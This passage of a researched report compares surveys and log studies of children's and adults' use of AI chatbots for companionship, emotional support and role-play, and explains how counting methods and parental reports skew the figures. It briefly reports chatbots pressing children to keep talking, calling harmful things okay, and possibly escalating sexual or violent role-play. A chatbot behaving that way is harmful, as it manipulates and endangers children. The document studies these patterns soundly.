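Maheux and colleagues think their figures probably understate risky use. Children whose parents pay to monitor them presumably get more supervision than most, and a child who wants to write something explicit has good reason to switch the keyboard off first.

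The study could also overstate sexual role-play. Some parents buy monitoring software because they're already worried about their child. And the study covers only typing in dedicated mobile apps, so it misses chatbots that children open in a browser. Children probably do homework in a browser on a laptop, while role-play apps are made for phones. If so, the study undercounts tool use and makes every other theme look more common than it is. It's hard to say which errors are larger, so I wouldn't treat 15% as either a minimum or a maximum for sexual role-play among American children.

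The study also leaves out the chatbots inside Snapchat and Meta's apps, because it covers only apps whose main purpose is AI. It doesn't include chatbots' replies either, so when a story turned sexual or violent, the researchers couldn't tell whether the child or the chatbot had taken it there. They raise the possibility that chatbots start or escalate some of these exchanges. This matters to developers because they can change a chatbot's behavior much more easily than a child's curiosity.

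Six of the nine authors work for Aura, which sells monitoring software and so benefits when parents worry about what their children type. Two of those six own shares in the company. Two of the university authors have also done paid or expert work in litigation over social media. These interests don't make the results wrong. The article went through peer review and includes the instructions given to the model, but the raw text is private and the quotations are invented examples, so outsiders can't check how the researchers applied a label such as "violence".

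### What British and Australian children report

Surveys can include children who use a browser, a school computer or Snapchat. In the UK, children are now more likely than adults to use chatbots, according to Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026), published in November by the country's communications regulator. Children of the Digital Age's *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026), from an online-safety education group, gives more detail. Ofcom surveyed 2,004 children aged 8 to 17, along with their parents, in August and September. Of the children who go online, 81% had used a chatbot in the previous six months. (Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* gives the same 81% for ages 11 to 17 only.)

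Among children who used chatbots, 53% used them for schoolwork and 9% for company or someone to talk to. They could give more than one reason. That 9% is equal to about 7% of all children who go online. Our Safer Schools (2026) reports a similar figure from earlier in the year, when 11% of 8- to 17-year-olds who used AI had used it as someone to talk to or "as a friend".

Australia's online-safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, asked about personal use in much more detail when it surveyed 1,950 children aged 10 to 17 in February and March. *Talking to machines* (Herbert, Lister and colleagues, 2026) reports that some 78% had used an AI assistant, the report's term for a general-purpose chatbot, and 70% had used ChatGPT. Only 8% had ever used a companion product.

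Of the Australian children surveyed who had used AI, 91% had used it for information, translation or learning, and 54% for something personal or social. *Who's Raising Our Children—Parents or AI?* (Leaver, 2026) wrongly gives the 54% as a share of all Australian children. As a share of all the children surveyed, it would be about 43%.

The 54% is much higher than Ofcom's 9% because it includes more kinds of use. A third of the Australian users had asked for advice about their physical health, and a third had asked for advice about what to do in a situation. Smaller shares had talked about their feelings or challenges (22%), asked about mental health or wellbeing (20%) or used the chatbot to hang out or chat (17%). Many children evidently want advice from a chatbot but not company. When eSafety asked why they used AI, only about 5% said it was for company or to feel less lonely, which is closer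 to what Ofcom asked about.

This also explains some of the difference from the Aura study. Its definition of tool use includes asking a question, so a girl who asks ChatGPT about period pain may count as a tool user in one study and a personal user in the other.

Both studies found more social use among younger children. In Australia, 21% of users aged 10 to 12 had used a chatbot to hang out or chat, compared with 15% of those aged 16 and 17. The older group was more likely to have asked for advice about mental health or wellbeing (24% compared with 16%).

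Romance is harder to compare. Only 7% of the Australian teenagers who used AI said they had used it to flirt, date or be romantic, but children may have under-reported this because eSafety recruited them through their parents from online survey panels. Herbert and colleagues acknowledge that some may have hidden their use of companion products. They were also surprised that only 45% of the children who had used a companion product reported using it for any of the listed personal purposes. They suggest that children may have been reluctant to report these uses, or that the list may have been incomplete.

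Chatbot use also differs between groups of children. Among the 126 users with a diagnosed mental health condition, 39% had asked a chatbot for advice about mental health or wellbeing, compared with 18% of users without a disability. Among the 86 teenage users whom the report describes as sexually diverse, 21% had used AI for flirting or romance, compared with 5% of their straight peers. The gaps are wide, but the exact percentages are uncertain because these two groups were small.

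The survey offers some evidence of what chatbots said to users, which the Aura keyboard couldn't record. A fifth of users reported at least one potentially inappropriate or harmful interaction. Eight percent said a chatbot had tried to keep them talking when they wanted to stop, and 4% said one had suggested that something harmful to them was okay. Among teenagers, 4% had chatted with a chatbot about kissing or sex. eSafety didn't ask who had started those conversations, so the survey doesn't show that either.

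### From homework to personal talk

*From homework to heartache*, eSafety's press release for the survey, says many children first use AI as a practical tool and later turn to it for personal advice. Leaver, a professor of internet studies, goes further and writes that most children who discussed personal issues first used the tools for other reasons, such as homework or entertainment. So a parent who approves a chatbot for homework, and reasonably assumes it will be used for that, may be wrong.

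eSafety asked children who had used a chatbot for personal reasons how soon they had started chatting about "quite personal things". For ChatGPT, 9% said the first time they used it, 34% after a few uses and 35% after using it lots of times. The rest weren't sure or didn't want to say. Herbert and colleagues infer from the delay that practical use gradually becomes more personal as familiarity, and perhaps trust, grows. They may well be right, but the survey didn't measure this, because the question was about when personal talk began and not what had first brought the child to ChatGPT.

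Children could delay bringing up personal matters without growing more trusting, though. Suppose each child has a constant one-in-ten chance of bringing up something personal every time they open ChatGPT. About 10% would first do so on their first use and about 31% between their second and fifth, close to the survey's 9% and 34%.

The reasons children gave for using AI provide some further support. Only 29% of users gave a personal or social reason, but 54% had used AI in a personal or social way, so at least a quarter of users had used it that way without giving such a reason. Some of that gap comes from the categories. eSafety counts asking ChatGPT about a sprained ankle as a personal use, but a boy who did this might well say he wanted help with a problem.

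Showing that children's use becomes more personal would require following the same children over time. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found such a shift in donated ChatGPT histories, but the donors were paid online workers, not schoolchildren. The Aura study found that when children sought friendship or emotional support from a chatbot, they often used the same app as a tool on the same day. A parent or school that approves a chatbot for homework is therefore often approving an app that the child will also use to talk about being lonely, whether or not the homework came first.

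## Why studies of the same behaviour give different figures

Chatterji and colleagues found that about 2% of ChatGPT messages concerned relationships and personal reflection. Robb and Mann found that 72% of American teenagers had used an AI companion. Both figures could be accurate, because Chatterji and colleagues counted messages and Robb and Mann counted people. The studies also differ in the period they cover, what they treat as companionship, who took part, and whether the researchers analysed what people typed or asked them about it.

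### Counting messages and counting people

A message share is the fraction of all messages that are of a given kind. A user share is the fraction of users who send at least one such message in a given period. You can't calculate one from the other without knowing how the messages are spread among users.

ChatGPT's users were sending about 26 messages each per week in July 2025. If 2% of messages are personal, the average user sends 26 × 0.02, or 0.52, personal messages a week. Suppose for simplicity that everyone sends exactly 26 messages. The user share then depends on who sends the personal ones:

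- If some people send nothing but personal messages, 2% of users account for all of them.
- If personal messages fall at random, the chance that someone sends none in a week is 0.98^26, or about 59%. The other 41% of users send at least one.
- If nobody sends more than one, 52% of users send one.

The same 2% of messages could therefore come from 2% of users, from 52%, or from any share in between. Some people send far more than 26 messages, so the share of users could even be below 2%. If everyone who sent personal messages sent 260 of them a week, 0.2% of users could account for them all. The 41% is probably too high, because personal messages tend to come in runs. Someone who starts describing a breakup will usually send several messages about it. If 12% of users each sent four or five personal messages a week, those would also make up about 2% of all messages.

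Maheux and colleagues collected records of what American children typed through the Aura keyboard, which allow a comparison on real data. They counted both the days on which a theme came up and the children who ever raised it between January and September 2025. The last column shows the number of days divided by the number of children.

| Theme | Share of days | Share of children | Days per child who raised it |
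|---|---|---|---|
| Using the chatbot as a tool | 62% | 83% | 9.4 |
| Violence, including in role-play | 15% | 21% | 9.2 |
| Sexual role-play | 15% | 16% | 11.8 |
| Other role-play | 9% | 18% | 6.0 |
| Romantic role-play | 8% | 15% | 7.1 |
| Friend-like talk | 6% | 25% | 3.1 |
| Requests for sexual information or images | 3% | 16% | 2.6 |
| Support for sadness, anxiety or loneliness | 3% | 12% | 3.1 |
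| Practice for real social situations | 3% | 15% | 2.4 |
| Support for anger or frustration | 1% | 8% | 2.3 |

Support for sadness or anxiety came up on 3% of days, but 12% of the children sought it at some point. The figures for friend-like talk are 6% and 25%. The figure for sexual role-play hardly changes between the two measures, because a fairly small group of children returned to it repeatedly. It occurred on almost five times as many days as requests for sexual information or images, although nearly the same number of children did each (544 and 527).

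The choice of unit can change the ranking of uses as well as their size. If we count days, the most common theme after tool use is violence. If we count children, it is friend-like talk, ignoring the third of children who typed only a greeting or nothing of substance on at least one day.

### A week, a year or ever

Studying a longer period raises the share of users who have ever used a chatbot for a given purpose, but leaves the share of messages for that purpose roughly the same. If 2% of messages are personal in every week of the year, then 2% are personal over the whole year. But someone who confides in a chatbot once, in December, counts towards the user share for the year and for only one of its twelve months.

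The UK AI Security Institute surveyed 2,028 people and found that 33% had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year, 8% did so weekly and 4% did so daily. If the 8% includes daily users, 76% of those who used AI this way did so less than once a week; if it doesn't, 64% did. The institute's executive summary leaves out the one-year period and reports the 33% as "over a third of UK citizens".

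The three figures also suggest that the weekly users are largely the same people each week. If a random 8% of the population, chosen again each week, had turned to AI for emotional support, 99% of people would have done so by the end of the year.

Figures for children are also lower when only frequent use is counted. Common Sense Media found in 2026 that 37% of American 9- to 17-year-olds who use AI had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it. Only 5% did so daily and another 8% weekly, while 14% did so less than once a month. Robb and Mann's 72% includes every teenager who had used an AI companion even once. About 52% used one at least a few times a month, 34% at least a few times a week, and 13% every day.

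When researchers ask about frequency in words instead of dates, the result depends on which answers they count. Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, asked British adults who used chatbots at least weekly how often they used them for personal and emotional support. Some 12% said "very often", 19% "occasionally" and 24% "very rarely". The headline figure of 31% combines "very often" and "occasionally". Including "very rarely" would have raised it to 55%.

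A survey of people's habits can also give a different figure from a log of one week's use, even if everyone remembers and answers accurately. Someone who confides in ChatGPT once a month will describe the habit as monthly, but has about a one in four chance of appearing in any given week's log. The log should therefore show more people confiding that week than would call themselves weekly users.

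### What counts as a companion

Before asking teenagers about AI companions, Robb and Mann defined the term for them as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want", designed for conversations that feel personal and meaningful. Their examples included chatting about your day, talking through feelings, getting a different perspective on something tough, inventing a character, and role-playing with one from a favourite show. They named Character.AI and Replika, and said that using ChatGPT or Claude as a companion could count too. They excluded homework helpers, image generators and voice assistants that only answer questions.

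The teenagers then answered the question "How often do you interact with AI companions?", and the 72% are those who didn't say never. That group would include a girl who talked to a Character.AI boyfriend every night, and might reasonably include a boy who had once asked ChatGPT what to do about an argument with a friend.

Answers to a follow-up question show how much the breadth of the definition matters. Of all the teenagers, 18% said they used companions to practise conversation or social skills, 12% for emotional or mental health support, 12% for role-play, 9% as a friend or best friend and 8% for romantic or flirtatious interactions. Many chose more than one, and 33% chose at least one. Since 72% had used a companion, more than half of those users (at least 39% of all the teenagers) reported no social use.

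Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital asked a narrower question in a survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Gault (2026) reports in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* that 33% had used AI as a companion, 68% had asked it for advice and 82% had used it to look up information. If the survey had counted advice as companionship, its figure would have been at least 68%, close to Robb and Mann's 72%. Including one more common activity in the definition can therefore double the result, though the definition may not explain the whole gap between the two surveys, because their samples differ in age and country.

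Small changes in wording also matter. Gault's article first says that 33% of the young people had an AI companion and later that 33% had used AI as one. A student who tried it for an evening has used AI as a companion, but probably wouldn't say they have one. Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026) reports a separate survey by the youth organisation Young Life, in which more than a third of young people across 11 countries did say they had one.

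Some of the agreement between these results must be coincidence. Robb and Mann's figure for social use and the AI Security Institute's figure for emotional use are both 33%, but Robb and Mann's total includes practising conversations, the institute asked about a single year, and Gallup's participants were mostly older than Robb and Mann's.

Definitions also get lost when other people repeat a figure. Futurism said that Robb and Mann had defined companions as distinct from general-use chatbots like ChatGPT. Someone who read only that account would conclude that nearly three quarters of American teenagers had used something like Character.AI, but use of Character.AI itself was 9% in Pew's survey.

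### Who took part, and who the percentage is of

Almost no one could have been counted in both the 2% and the 72%. Chatterji and colleagues, who reported the 2%, excluded users under 18, while Robb and Mann, who reported the 72%, surveyed only people aged 13 to 17. The 2% also covers only ChatGPT. A teenager who confides in Snapchat's chatbot could be in the 72%, but those conversations would not appear in ChatGPT's logs.

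Some surveys report percentages of everyone surveyed and others report percentages of users, and the two are easy to mix up. Klein (2025), in *One-Third of Teens Are as ‘Satisfied’ Talking to a Chatbot*, writes that about a third of the students who had used AI companions did so for social interaction. The figure is actually a third of all the teenagers in the survey, or about 46% of companion users. Common Sense Media's 37% for discussing feelings, by contrast, is a share of children who use AI, and comes to about 32% of all children.

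A sample can match the population in age, gender and region and still be unusual in other ways that affect the results. Enock and Margetts designed theirs to represent the UK on those three measures, and 93% of it had used a chatbot. They cite two other British surveys, from 2025 and 2026, that put the figure at 40% and 58%. Growing use may explain part of the gap, but the way Enock and Margetts recruited probably explains more. They used Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and a 70-year-old who fills in online surveys for money is unlikely to be typical of that age group. Nearly nine in ten of their participants rated their own digital skills as good or very good.

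This also affects estimates of rarer uses. About 20% of Enock and Margetts' participants had used an AI companion at least once. If companion use is equally common among chatbot users nationally, but only 58% of adults have used a chatbot, the national figure would be closer to 13%.

Robb and Mann's sample was stronger. Of the 1,060 teenagers, 719 came from a panel recruited from randomly selected households, and the other 341 from a commercial panel that people join through adverts and invitations. The margin of sampling error is 4.2 percentage points, so chance can't explain much of the gap between 72% and Gallup's 33%. But the response rate for the randomly recruited part was only about 10% after refusals at each stage. The researchers adjusted the results for age, sex, region, race and parents' education, but this won't correct the bias if teenagers who like technology are more willing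 to answer surveys about it.

Selection affects collections of conversations too. Axios' *The risks of giving ChatGPT more personality* reports that about 10% of the chats in a Washington Post analysis of ChatGPT conversations seemed to be about emotions, around five times the share in OpenAI's study. Journalists can't draw a random sample from OpenAI's logs, so they have to use conversations that became available in some other way, which may not be typical. If 2% of all chats are emotional, an emotional chat would have to be about 5.4 times as likely as any other chat to enter a collection for the collection to reach 10%. That could happen if people like to share conversations that moved them. People might instead avoid sharing such conversations, which would make the figure too low.

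The difference in definitions may well explain more of the gap than selection does. "About emotions" covers more than OpenAI's category for relationships and personal reflection, and may be closer to its "expressing" category, which made up 11% of messages. The Post also counted whole chats, not messages. For these reasons, the Post's 10% isn't good evidence that OpenAI's figure is too low.

### How accurately people report their own use

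Robb and Mann acknowledge that teenagers may under-report behaviour they think others will disapprove of and over-report behaviour that seems acceptable. The true figure would be higher than 72% if embarrassment led some teenagers to hide their use of companions, and lower if some confused ordinary chatbots with companions, as Robb suspected.

Some respondents also answer questions about things they haven't done. Robb and Mann asked all the teenagers how conversations with AI companions compared with conversations with their real-life friends, and 98% answered. Since 28% had never used a companion, at least a quarter of the sample made the comparison without having tried one. The finding that 67% consider AI conversations less satisfying therefore partly reflects the reputation of AI companions.

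Maheux and colleagues cite a 2021 meta-analysis of studies that compared people's reports of their use of older technologies with records from their devices, and conclude that most users can't report their digital behaviour accurately. It's unclear how far this applies to chatbots. Remembering whether you have ever told ChatGPT about a breakup is probably easier than estimating how many hours a week you spend on Instagram. Self-report may therefore be more reliable for whether people have ever used a chatbot for a given purpose than for how often they do.

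Answers to a survey question about AI use can also vary widely depending on who is answering, how honest they are and how much attention they are paying. For *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), researchers asked people at the end of an online survey whether they had used a language model to help them fill it in, and promised that the answer wouldn't affect their pay. Nobody on Prolific said yes, but 38.8% did on MTurk, another site that pays people for small tasks. The researchers suspect that some of those who said yes hadn't used one and were answering at random. Most of the others were presumably honest, since software had already caught 89.5% of those who said yes copying and pasting.

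Two sources on American teenagers can be loosely compared, because Robb and Mann's survey and the Aura records both date from 2025 and Maheux and colleagues borrowed some of the survey's categories. When the survey figures are converted to shares of companion users, about 17% used companions for emotional support, 13% as a friend and 11% for romance. Among children in the Aura study, who had all used a chatbot app, 12% sought support for sadness or anxiety, 25% had friend-like conversations and 15% did romantic role-play.

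The survey figure for romance may be lower because some teenagers were too embarrassed to admit to it, but the Aura study also included younger children, who role-played more. The friendship figures differ because the Aura study counts asking a chatbot how its day is going as friend-like talk, and few teenagers would say on that basis that they used it "as a friend or best friend". For emotional support, more teenagers reported it than the keyboard data showed. The comparison doesn't clearly show that teenagers were hiding a great deal, though it is too crude to rule that out.

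A better test would compare people's answers with their own chat logs. Some recent research has partly done this. *Using AI-based Learning Assistants in Higher Education* (2026) analyses logs covering 77,543 students enrolled at a distance-learning university, while most earlier studies in the field relied on much smaller surveys. Using logs avoids the problems of memory and embarrassment, but the study can't show how large those problems were because it didn't also ask the students about their use. In 2025 OpenAI ran an automated analysis of nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions and surveyed some users, then looked for connections between how people felt about ChatGPT and what their conversations were like. This is useful for studying attachment, but it doesn't test whether people accurately remember what they use ChatGPT for.

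### How small errors distort rare uses

Analysing conversations directly avoids relying on people's memory, but the software that labels them also makes mistakes. When a behaviour accounts for a small share of messages, a few wrong labels can inflate that share, as the earlier discussion of OpenAI's method showed. Such errors distort the share of users much more, because someone who sends many messages has many chances to be mislabelled.

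If a model wrongly labels 1% of ordinary messages as personal, a user who sends 26 ordinary messages in a week has about a 23% chance (1 − 0.99^26) of at least one wrong label. Researchers would report that about 23% of users had sent a personal message even if nobody had. Over four weeks, that figure would rise to about 65%, while the share of messages labelled personal would still be only one percentage point too high.

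The Aura study's finding that 12% of children sought support for sadness or anxiety calls for some caution, because even a low rate of labelling errors could inflate it. The researchers' model labelled 1,292 of 42,355 days as including such support. If it had wrongly labelled just 1% of the days without such support, about 410 of the 1,292 would be mistakes. If those mistakes were spread across different children, they could account for a good part of the 417 who appear to have sought support. The model may well have been more accurate than this, and it will also have missed some real cases. Still, the 12% is less reliable than the 83% for tool use.

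Researchers can correct for these errors if they know how common they are. If a model catches a fraction s of the real cases and wrongly labels a fraction f of everything else, then

true share = (reported share − f) / (s − f)

Suppose a study reports that 2% of messages show a behaviour, using a model that catches 90% of real cases. If the model never labels other messages wrongly, the true share is 2.2%. If it wrongly labels 0.5% of them, the true share is 1.7%. At 1% the true share falls to 1.1%, and at 2% there are no real cases at all, even though the model is right about 98% of ordinary messages, which sounds like good performance.

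Overseers often care most about the rarest behaviours. In late 2025, according to Axios, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its users sent messages in a given week that suggested heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Two examples with invented error rates show how far the true figure could differ. If the method wrongly flagged one user in a thousand and caught 90% of real cases, the true figure would be about 0.06%, or roughly 400,000 of 700 million weekly users. If it flagged nobody wrongly but missed half of the real cases, the true figure would be 0.3%, or roughly 2 million users. Without the real error rates, an estimate like OpenAI's is best treated as a rough indication of scale.

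Careless answers have a similar effect on surveys. If 4% of respondents tick yes or no at random, a use with a true share of 2% will appear as nearly 4%, while one with a true share of 72% will appear as 71%. Robb and Mann removed 11 interviews for signs of carelessness, such as finishing in less than a third of the usual time. Any careless respondents who remained would have little effect on the 72% figure, but could noticeably change the 8% who reported romantic or flirtatious use.

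### Which figure answers which question

An overseer needs the share of users to estimate how many people a rule would affect. The share of messages is more useful for estimating how much of a chatbot's traffic a new filter would have to handle. Daily and weekly figures are more relevant to worries about dependence than the share of people who have ever tried something. Each figure below is a reasonable answer to the question beside it, but most would be poor answers to the other questions.

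| Question | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| How much of adults' personal ChatGPT use is mainly about relationships or personal reflection? | 1.9% of messages | Chatterji and colleagues |
| How many American teenagers have ever used something they regard as an AI companion? | 72% | Robb and Mann |
| How many American teenagers use AI companions socially, including to practise conversation? | 33% | Robb and Mann |
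| How many American teenagers use an AI companion as a friend? | 9% | Robb and Mann |
| How many 15- to 22-year-olds across 16 countries have used AI as a companion? | 33% | Gallup, reported by Gault |
| How many people in the UK use AI for emotional purposes every day? | 4% | UK AI Security Institute |
| How many monitored American children with a chatbot app sought support from it for sadness or anxiety over nine months? | About 12% | Maheux and colleagues |
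| How many British children who use chatbots do so for company or someone to talk to? | 9% | Ofcom |

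## What parents believe about their children's use

Surveys of both parents and children are usually reported as showing that children use AI more than their parents think. The totals support this, but they are little help in estimating how many parents are mistaken. Parents also seem to overestimate some of the uses that worry them most, though part of that result comes from how the surveys ask the question.

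### Whether children use chatbots

Pew surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 and their parents online in autumn 2025. The polling company Ipsos recruited the teenagers through their parents. *What parents say about their teen’s AI use* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports that 51% of parents said their teenager used chatbots, 18% said their teenager didn't, and about three in ten weren't sure. Of the teenagers, 64% said they used chatbots.

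The 13-point gap is too large to be sampling error, which is about 3.3 points for each group. But it could exist even if no parent held a false belief, because the 13% of teenagers who account for it could all have parents who weren't sure.

Much worse situations would produce the same totals. The table shows three ways 100 families could match Pew's results, counting every parent who didn't say yes or no as unsure.

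| Parent's answer | Parents | Their teens who use chatbots, if no parent is wrong | If 10 parents are wrong | If as many as possible are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, my teen uses them" | 51 | 51 | 46 | 15 |
| Not sure | 31 | 13 | 13 | 31 |
| "No" | 18 | 0 | 5 | 18 |
| Total | 100 | 64 | 64 | 64 |

In the last column, 54 parents are wrong: 36 of those who said yes and all 18 who said no. The totals alone can't rule this out, but it is absurd as a description of real families, since parents would be right more often if they tossed a coin.

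If the teenagers answered truthfully, the totals imply that at least 13 of every 64 who use chatbots, or about a fifth, have a parent who doesn't know it. A parent who is unsure has a reason to ask, but one who is confident that their child doesn't use chatbots will probably see no need to.

A French survey found a similar gap for younger children. In June 2026 the polling company YouGov questioned 970 children aged 11 to 17 and 1,138 parents for Interface, a Berlin non-profit. *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026), by an Interface researcher, reports that 40% of 11- and 12-year-olds said they used general-purpose AI at least weekly. By parents' estimates, the figure was 26%.

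Euronews' *French kids use AI far more than their parents think, survey finds* (2026) reported this as only 26% of parents realising their children use the technology. That goes further than the data. The question was about weekly use, so a mother who knew her son used ChatGPT but thought he did so twice a month would not be among the 26%. Some of the 26% may also have children who don't use it weekly. The survey included more parents than children, so the samples can't consist entirely of matched parent-child pairs.

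The 14-point gap is also uncertain. If ages were evenly spread, the comparison involves roughly 280 children and 325 parents, and sampling error could shift the gap by seven or eight points in either direction.

French parents' estimates of their children's weekly AI use were lower than what children reported in every age group. EconoTimes' *French Parents Underestimate 11- and 12-Year-Olds’ Weekly Use of General-Purpose AI* (2026) gives figures for weekly use of any of four kinds of AI: general-purpose AI, voice assistants, AI built into social media, and AI companions. Among 11- and 12-year-olds, 56% reported weekly use, while parents estimated 44%. The figures were 62% and 52% for ages 13 to 15, and 70% and 61% for ages 16 and 17. The gap narrows slightly with age, but not by enough to show that parents know more about older teenagers' use.

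This broader measure depends on what a family thinks of as AI. According to The News International's *French parents underestimate children’s AI use, survey finds* (2026), a third of the 11- and 12-year-olds used voice assistants weekly. Their parents may have heard them talking to Siri without thinking of it as AI. Children can also be unsure whether they are using AI. In the UK Safer Internet Centre's *Smart tech, safe choices* (2026), a 10-year-old girl says, "Maybe I do and do not know that I am."

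### What matched answers show

To find out how many parents are mistaken, researchers have to compare each parent's answer with their own child's, because errors can cancel out in the totals. If 10% of parents wrongly said yes and another 10% wrongly said no, the totals for parents and children would match even though a fifth of parents were wrong.

Pew's sample would allow this comparison, because the teenagers and parents come from the same households, but McClain and colleagues compare only the totals. The Family Online Safety Institute's *GenAI Emerging Habits Hopes and Fears* (2023) paired parents and teenagers even more closely. In about 1,000 families in each of the United States, Germany and Japan, a parent filled in the first half of a questionnaire and a teenager aged 13 to 17 filled in the second. However, teenagers may be less candid on a form that a parent has just been filling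 in.

Deseret News' *Teens use AI more than parents think* (2024) reports that a 2024 Common Sense Media survey covered 1,045 American parents and their own teenagers, and that seven in ten of the teenagers had used some type of generative AI. NewsNation's *Most teens use AI with little oversight* reports that only 37% of the parents whose teenagers used AI were aware of it. The other 63%, or about 44% of all the families, would include both parents who wrongly said their teenagers hadn't used AI and parents who weren't sure.

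Parents seem to have become better informed since then. In Pew's survey, 51% of parents said their teenager used chatbots. If only 37% of the parents of users had known, they would have made up about 24% of all parents. The other 27% of parents would have had to say yes about teenagers who reported no use. That would be three quarters of the parents of non-users, which is hardly credible. If instead 5% of all parents wrongly said yes, as in the middle column of the table, then 72% of the parents of users knew. Some of the improvement may come from the wording of the question, since chatbots are easier to recognise than "generative AI", which covers many other products.

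Even when researchers compare parents' answers with those of their own children, they can't always tell who is wrong. If a survey reaches a boy through parents who forbid chatbots, he might falsely deny using them, and his answer would then match his parents' mistaken one.

### What parents think children use AI for

Pew asked parents which uses they would accept, but not which ones they thought their teenager had tried. Few accepted emotional support and fewer than a third accepted casual conversation. Some teenagers use chatbots for both, and McClain and colleagues found that 16% had used one for casual conversation. The parents' answers don't show that they are unaware of this, because a father can dislike the idea of his daughter confiding in ChatGPT and still be fairly sure that she does.

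Common Sense Media has asked parents more directly what their children use AI for. For *What Kids and Families Think About AI Across the EU* (Della Volpe, Arthur and colleagues, 2026), YouGov surveyed 557 parents and 539 teenagers aged 12 to 17 in Denmark, the Netherlands, Poland and Spain.

| Use of AI | Parents who think kids and teens use it this way | Teenagers who say they do |
|---|---|---|
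| Help with schoolwork | 59% | 48% |
| Creating images or videos | 47% | 27% |
| Finding information | 39% | 56% |
| Personal advice | 33% | 18% |
| Companionship | 20% | 5% |

(The parents' figure for schoolwork comes from Lisbon Council's *Youth Self-Report vs Parental Estimates of AI Use (2026)*, a chart of the same survey. It contradicts a passage in which Della Volpe and colleagues write that parents underestimate schoolwork.)

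An American version of the survey, which Common Sense Media (2026) released in March, had similar results. According to *Here are 3 big ways that parents and youth differ on AI*, 23% of parents said that young people used AI primarily for companionship, compared with 8% of young people. For brainstorming, the parents' figure was too low, at 21% compared with 35%.

Della Volpe and colleagues conclude that European parents "overread" emotional and creative uses. They may be right that parents overestimate these uses, but the survey can't show by how much, because parents answered about "kids and teens" in general while teenagers answered about themselves. The 20% is the share of parents who chose companionship as something young people use AI for, not parents' average estimate of how many do. Even if every parent knew that the true figure was 5%, the share choosing companionship could be anywhere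 from 0% to 100%, depending on how many took the question to be about what some teenagers do and how many took it to be about typical teenagers.

People also have reason to choose more options when they describe a whole generation than when they describe themselves. Parents chose an average of about 2.0 of the five uses in the table, and teenagers about 1.5. Teenagers do something similar when asked about their peers, which is hard to attribute to being out of touch with their own generation. The UK Safer Internet Centre found that 73% of 13- to 17-year-olds thought people their age relied heavily on AI for studying and homework, but only 60% said they used it themselves for help with either.

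Despite this, parents ranked the five uses in nearly the right order. Both groups put companionship last and personal advice next to last. The exception is finding information, which teenagers put first and parents third. It's also the only use for which the parents' figure is lower than the teenagers', even though the wording probably pushed parents' figures up. The survey's best-supported finding about parents' errors is therefore that they underestimate how much teenagers use AI to look things up.

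The teenagers' figure for companionship could also be too low, because YouGov reached them through their parents and using AI for companionship is hard to admit. In the British survey, which also included younger children, 12% used AI for friendship or companionship and 17% for advice or support with personal issues. If the true figure in the four European countries is closer to 12%, parents overestimated by less.

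Parents may judge their own children differently from other people's. In a foreword to the British report, the chief executive of Nominet, which funded the research, writes that 54% of young people use AI for homework but only 31% of parents think their children do. European parents who were asked about young people in general gave too high a figure, so parents might believe that other people's children rely on ChatGPT while their own do not. However, 31% is also the share of British children who said they used AI to do their homework for them. The foreword may give that figure for parents by mistake, so the comparison needs checking.

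None of these surveys asked parents how common cheating is. About half of the European parents (49%) said that using AI in school assignments was unethical and deserved consequences, but this doesn't show how often they think it happens. In Pew's survey, 59% of American teenagers said that students at their school used AI to cheat at least somewhat often. Only one in ten said they did all or most of their own schoolwork with a chatbot's help, but this doesn't measure cheating, because a student can cheat on a single essay and not all help is cheating.

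### Why parents miss some uses and exaggerate others

One app can serve many purposes, so seeing a child use it reveals little about what the child uses it for. BusinessGhana's *Parents think they know how kids use AI. They don't* describes a 17-year-old in New York, Isis Joseph, who uses AI every day for homework. She also uses it to decide where to eat, to find inspiration for her poetry and sometimes to ask about problems in her personal life. A parent who looked over her shoulder on a school night would probably see homework and could easily assume she used AI for nothing else.

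Roughly four in ten parents in Pew's survey had never talked to their teenager about chatbots. Parents in higher-income households were more likely to have had this conversation than those in households earning under $30,000 (56% against 43%). In Common Sense Media's (2026) survey of 9- to 17-year-olds, more than four in ten said no parent or guardian had ever talked with them about AI safety. Families who do talk probably discuss schoolwork most, because schools set rules about using chatbots for it and most parents accept that use. This is a guess, since the surveys didn't measure what families talked about.

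Children also keep things to themselves. Among the British children, 14% used AI to talk about things they felt they couldn't discuss with anyone else. In France, 14% of the 11- and 12-year-olds who used generative AI said they confided in it. Nayla, a 16-year-old interviewed by German researchers for Leibniz-HBI's *He Just Does Everything Right. He’s Simply Smart*, gave one reason, saying that AI "doesn't judge you" and was always nice. Some of the young people interviewed described something like friendship with AI, especially those who received little attention in everyday life.

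Ipsos bva's *Les jeunes et l'IA* (2026), a French survey, found that young people in general turned first to friends or parents with their problems, but those with generalised anxiety rated AI tools the easiest to talk to. This suggests that the children who make the most emotional use of chatbots may find it hardest to confide in their parents, so parents can't count on hearing about it. It doesn't prove that anxious teenagers hide their chatbot use. A girl might, for example, tell her mother that she talks to ChatGPT but not what about.

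Parental disapproval probably makes this worse. A teenager who expects a parent to object to emotional support from a chatbot, as most American parents would, has a reason not to mention it. So children may overestimate how readily they would tell a parent about a problem. Among the British children, 74% said they would talk to a parent or carer if they were worried about AI, but only a third of the American children who had seen something unsuitable from a chatbot had told a trusted adult.

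Overestimates presumably have a different source. Della Volpe and colleagues suggest that parents may be absorbing a public story that AI companions are replacing human contact. Parents hear about the worst cases in the news and see very little ordinary use. The same parent can therefore overestimate how many teenagers have an AI companion and not notice that their own child has one.

### What parents know, and what monitoring can add

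Parents know some important things that developers don't, such as their child's real age and who else uses the family tablet. They may also notice that a child has stopped seeing friends or sleeping properly, whichever chatbot the child uses.

Many parents don't feel able to do much with what they know about their children's AI use. Galissaire reports that 44% of French parents whose children used generative AI were uneasy about it, and that only 32% of parents felt they had enough support to help their children with it. British parents were more confident, with 72% saying they could talk to their child about using AI safely. But only 19% had set any rules for AI at home, and 13% knew where to turn for advice if they were worried.

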